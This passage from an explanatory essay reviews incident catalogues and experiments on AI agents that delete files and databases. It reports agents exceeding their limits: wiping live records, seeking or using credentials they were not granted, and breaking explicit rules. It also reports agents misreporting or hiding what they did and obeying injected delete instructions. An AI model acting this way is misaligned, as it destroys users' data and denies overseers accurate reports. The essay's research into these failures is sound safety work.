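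But carelessness explains less than it seems to. Yue is an alignment researcher, and the engineers in the Kiro case worked for the company that makes Kiro. If such people get the setup wrong, a product that is safe only when set up correctly will keep failing. Sottiaux seems to accept this. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, he called the deletions undesirable even when a user had deliberately switched off the protections, and OpenAI planned to steer more people toward safer settings. Blaming the user also does nothing for third parties, such as the rental businesses' customers, who had never chosen to rely on Cursor, or the person on the gym's waiting list, who hadn't configured anything.

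Some people see these incidents as ordinary accidents that attract attention because AI is involved. Amazon's comparison with a manual change is one example. Before OpenAI's notification became public, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of the Medicare case that he could not understand the attention to "an AI agent reading a website" when the FBI appeared to have suffered a huge data breach. People also delete home folders and production databases without using AI.

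The best answer to this comes from Railway, which wants agents as customers. Abdelwahab wrote that agents work faster than people, that their actions are more loosely connected to what someone asked for, and that after a mistake they tend to carry on where a person would stop and get help. In the PocketOS incident, the agent had the wrong credential and went looking for another, whereas an ordinary deployment script would have failed and printed an error. Access controls that were adequate for scripts may therefore be inadequate for agents, even if a person could have made each of the same errors. Individual incidents can't show whether agents make such errors more often than engineers with the same permissions.

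## What catalogues, session records and controlled replays found

Researchers have tried to find out how often agents fail and which part of the setup affects this. They have collected incidents, rebuilt them as tests, read the logs of ordinary coding work, and run agents on practice databases.

### Catalogues of incidents

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 487 records of agent-related events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. They merged duplicate reports and included a record only if they could open a supporting page and quote the passage that established the event. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself. In others, for example, an attacker targeted the AI, or a person acted on its output. Harm actually occurred in 81 of the 336 (24%).

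Incident databases don't record uneventful sessions, so the 24% of records that involved realized harm is not a failure rate. Of the 336 records, 242 are flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only 3 of those involved realized harm. The other 94 are real attacks and failures without an attacker, and 78 of those involved realized harm. The 24% therefore mostly reflects how much security researchers published. If they had published twice as many such findings with the same share of harm, the figure would have fallen to about 15% without any agent becoming safer. Leaving out the most prolific research site raises it from 24% to 31%.

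The same problem undermines the comparison between agents that needed approval and agents that didn't. Realized harm appears in 8% of the records where a person had to approve the agent's important actions, and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. This gap is not strong evidence for approval prompts, because 23 of the 25 records with approval are researchers' findings, while more than half of the fully autonomous ones are real attacks or failures. Kumar and colleagues warn against both readings, although their employer sells security products for agents and might have gained from a more alarming number.

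The catalogues also seem to differ in how often harm involves an attacker. Of the 72 incidents with realized harm that Wang and colleagues collected, 62 had no attacker. In the Registry, slightly more records of realized harm involve attacks (92) than failures without an attacker (87).

The inclusion rules probably explain most of this. Wang and colleagues excluded cases in which an agent did what its malicious owner wanted, and they put ten attack campaigns described in threat reports in a separate group. The Registry has a category for misuse, so it can record a criminal's use of an agent to break into companies as a real attack. The Registry also includes attacks on AI products in which no agent acted. These can't be the whole explanation, because attacks still lead by 44 to 34 among the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Wang and colleagues' narrower collection is more useful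 to someone deciding whether to let an agent into a company's files, while the Registry is more useful to someone worried about what criminals do with agents.

Catalogues with other inclusion rules reach different totals, so a count of AI agent incidents means very little without the rules behind it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws 695 incidents from two general repositories, counting only actual failures or harms that arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it. The evaluation group METR lists only 44 in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, because it looks for agents that knowingly went beyond what the user intended. In 25 of these, the agent also took some step to hide what it had done, but in none did it effectively disable monitoring or erase the logs.

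A catalogue can still show what kinds of failure occur. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of them with confirmed harm. They found the model at fault in 168 reports and the harness in 218. Many reports fell into both groups, as the Kiro outage would. The harness's share is probably inflated, because 205 of the reports are GitHub issues, and people go to GitHub to report software defects.

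### Rebuilding incidents with a control

To test what causes such incidents, Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of them as 108 offline tests with fake data. Nearly every test has a matched control, an identical test without the suspected cause. After each run, a program checks the files, database or payment ledger for harm, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

In the Replit test, the agent works under a declared code freeze and has to fix a broken search for executives in a demo application. As in the search page example, running the project's tests wipes live records, 1,206 in this case. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. The records survived in all 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. However, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 60 further sessions.

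The replay is good evidence that Replit was right to separate its databases, but much weaker evidence about what happened to Jason Lemkin's data. Nobody has shown that a test run deleted the data, and his agent's explanation was that it ran commands after some queries came back empty. The replay also used newer models, a different harness and one short task instead of nine days of conversation. It can't show whether Lemkin's agent deleted the data directly or wiped it as a side effect of running tests, perhaps without recognizing that the tests would violate the freeze.

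Across all the tests, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The low rate in the controls is expected, because the researchers designed them so that even a deliberately reckless script could not cause the harm. The models' rates are more informative than the contrast, since they show that current models still fall into ordinary traps fairly often when a task contains one. These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because every test contains a trap taken from a reported incident.

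Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the tests. That figure includes successes with older or weaker models and with tests they adjusted after the first runs. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 tests. The researchers never reproduced it in their versions of the Kiro and DataTalks.Club deletions, but those reports could still be accurate, because public accounts usually leave out the conversation that led up to the damage.

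Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the tests, where the other five models ranged from 15% to 35%. (Another 30 tests gave no result because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.)

The most encouraging result comes from two products in real use, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers ran both unattended through ten tests of destructive actions, repeating each test three times. Neither product caused any harm in nine of the tests, including the Replit one, but both caused harm in every run of the remaining test. The user's documents were in Apple's iCloud, which had left empty placeholders on the computer, and the agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

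I would not credit the products' safeguards with much of this, because the same models did almost as well in the researchers' own harness. There were also only three runs, so a failure that occurs in one session in ten would have about a 73% chance of going unseen.

### Warnings, rules and approval

Wang and colleagues tried several changes, one at a time, on tests in which a model caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions when nothing was changed. One was repeating a rule in the user's message.

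| Change to the test | Sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| Unrelated note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6; up to 62% for the others |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |

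In the Replit test, for example, the effective note stated that the tests drop the production database. It may have helped partly because agents often act without noticing the hazard. In 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent never mentioned the hazard before acting, although an earlier tool output had shown it in 64 of them. Missing the hazard doesn't explain every failure, however. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, went ahead despite a warning right before the harmful step in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions.

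Agents also broke the rules in a test based on the Hugging Face intrusion. Fifty agents needed a key they didn't have, and their instructions forbade messaging other agents. Thirty-nine asked for the key on a shared message board anyway.

People can only warn about hazards they know of, and nobody at PocketOS knew how much its token could do. Zhong and colleagues tested a filesystem that doesn't depend on such foresight. It shows the agent what each command changed and holds the changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. This was a small test by the system's own designers. The approach seems right for files on a local disk, but it would not have helped with Railway's API.

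Requiring the simulated user's approval prevented all harm, and only GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks than it did without any defense. The other four models finished a larger share, so the drop may be peculiar to that model, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical. The bigger problem is that the simulated user never got careless, whereas real people who get too many prompts start approving everything or turn the prompts off, as Zhong and colleagues point out.

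### Ordinary coding sessions

Estimating how often agents fail requires records of sessions that weren't selected for their failures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The study counted a failure only when the developer objected to something or corrected it in the chat. A language model found candidate episodes, and a second pass removed nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118.

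In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. In another 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history or deleting unsaved work.

That is roughly one such episode per 1,900 sessions. If the rate held more widely, a million sessions would produce about 500, enough for a steady stream of alarming stories even if agents nearly always leave the system intact. I would treat the rate as very rough, and probably too low for serious losses. The sample includes only developers who chose to publish their logs, and it leaves out private company projects. It would also miss damage that someone discovered a week later or never noticed. The severity labels are unreliable too, since the model that assigned them agreed with the human experts only 64% of the time.

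The most common failure, at 38% of episodes, was breaking an explicit instruction. These violations were often minor, and they include cases where an agent kept asking for confirmation after a developer had told it to stop asking. Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per user message fell, but broken instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of failures.

Tang and colleagues argue that the low rate of damage depends on developers watching the agents. Where the log showed how a problem ended, the agent had fixed it unprompted in only 3% of cases. That figure is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers found episodes by looking for objections and would tend to miss mistakes that agents fixed before anyone objected. Their comparison of settings is more persuasive. When agents damaged something in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate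 more, the damage reached systems outside the project in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% in code editors.

### Damage to databases

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) studied what limits the damage after such a mistake. They registered their hypotheses before running the experiments, but several of the most useful results come from later analyses.

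In the first part, a script rather than an AI applied up to 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table, to each of four common databases, using each one's default login. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and database lost data permanently, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor recommends. The researchers took that backup just before the mistake, which is close to the best case, whereas PocketOS could restore only an old backup.

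In the second part, language models worked on tasks in nine database systems. Using the default login, agents permanently lost protected records in about 15% of trials on MySQL, but in none of 432 on Cassandra, which automatically takes a snapshot before anyone drops or empties a table. In more than half of the trials with a loss, only a backup copy of the orders table was lost, usually because the task told the agent to remove everything not on a list and the backup wasn't listed. It is hard to blame an agent for following such an instruction literally, which is another reason to store backups where agents can't delete them.

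Least privilege helped on Valkey but not on PostgreSQL. On PostgreSQL, agents lost original records in 21 of 432 trials with the default login and in 21 of 432 with restricted permissions. The restrictions stopped them from dropping or emptying a table but still let them delete rows, which ordinary work requires. Some agents that failed to empty a table deleted rows from it instead. On Valkey, most of the losses came from commands that wipe a whole database, and withholding those commands reduced the number of trials with such losses from 48 to 0.

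The researchers had also planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. The password was exposed to the agent in 106 of the restricted trials, and the agent used it in 24 of those, mostly to make a change the user had requested but the agent's own login didn't allow. The PocketOS agent did much the same with the token it found.

All of these results come from small open-weight models, most with 4 to 12 billion parameters, running on one laptop. On three of the database systems, the models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks. The loss percentages are therefore a poor guide to commercial agents, but which actions a permission blocks and what data a backup restores don't depend on the model.

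### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The clearest agreement concerns agents' accounts of their own actions, which were unreliable in every study that measured them.

| Study | Finding about the agents' accounts |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.6-luna's final message omitted or denied the harm in 18 of 49 harmful sessions, a smaller share than Gemini 3.5 Flash's |
| Tang and colleagues | The agent misreported its work in 22.6% of failure episodes |
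| Zhong and colleagues | Where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of reports and gave a false account in 11% |
| Kaya and colleagues | At least 20% of damaging trials ended without a usable account, mostly because the agent ran out of turns |

These percentages measure different things, and many of the omissions are probably not attempts to hide anything. An agent that never noticed it was using the live database, for example, would not know there was damage to report. Either way, the user isn't told, so it is sensible to check the system itself, as Lemkin eventually did with the rollback.

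Experiments on prompt injection gave very different results. In the database study, the small models obeyed a note telling them to delete records 35% to 48% of the time on the four SQL systems. Wang and colleagues ran five current models through tests based on twelve known attacks against real products, and the models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. Much of the gap is probably because newer, larger models resist injection better, though the attacks also differed. A company that runs a small model to save money may be giving up that protection.

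The results on permissions also conflict. With checks such as narrower credentials and spending limits, harm occurred in only 2% to 5% of replayed sessions, but in the database study, standard restrictions barely changed the loss of original records on PostgreSQL. This is probably because the replays used defenses taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes, so each one addressed a known danger, while the database study used general-purpose permissions that still allowed some of the harmful actions. "Least privilege" can mean either kind of restriction, and operators who haven't yet had the accident will usually have the general-purpose kind.

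Wang and colleagues found that differences between tests explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models only 2%. This supports the case for safer tools and permissions, but the models could still be at fault, since all five could share the same weakness. None of these studies gave human engineers the same tasks and access, so Amazon's comparison with a manual change remains untested.
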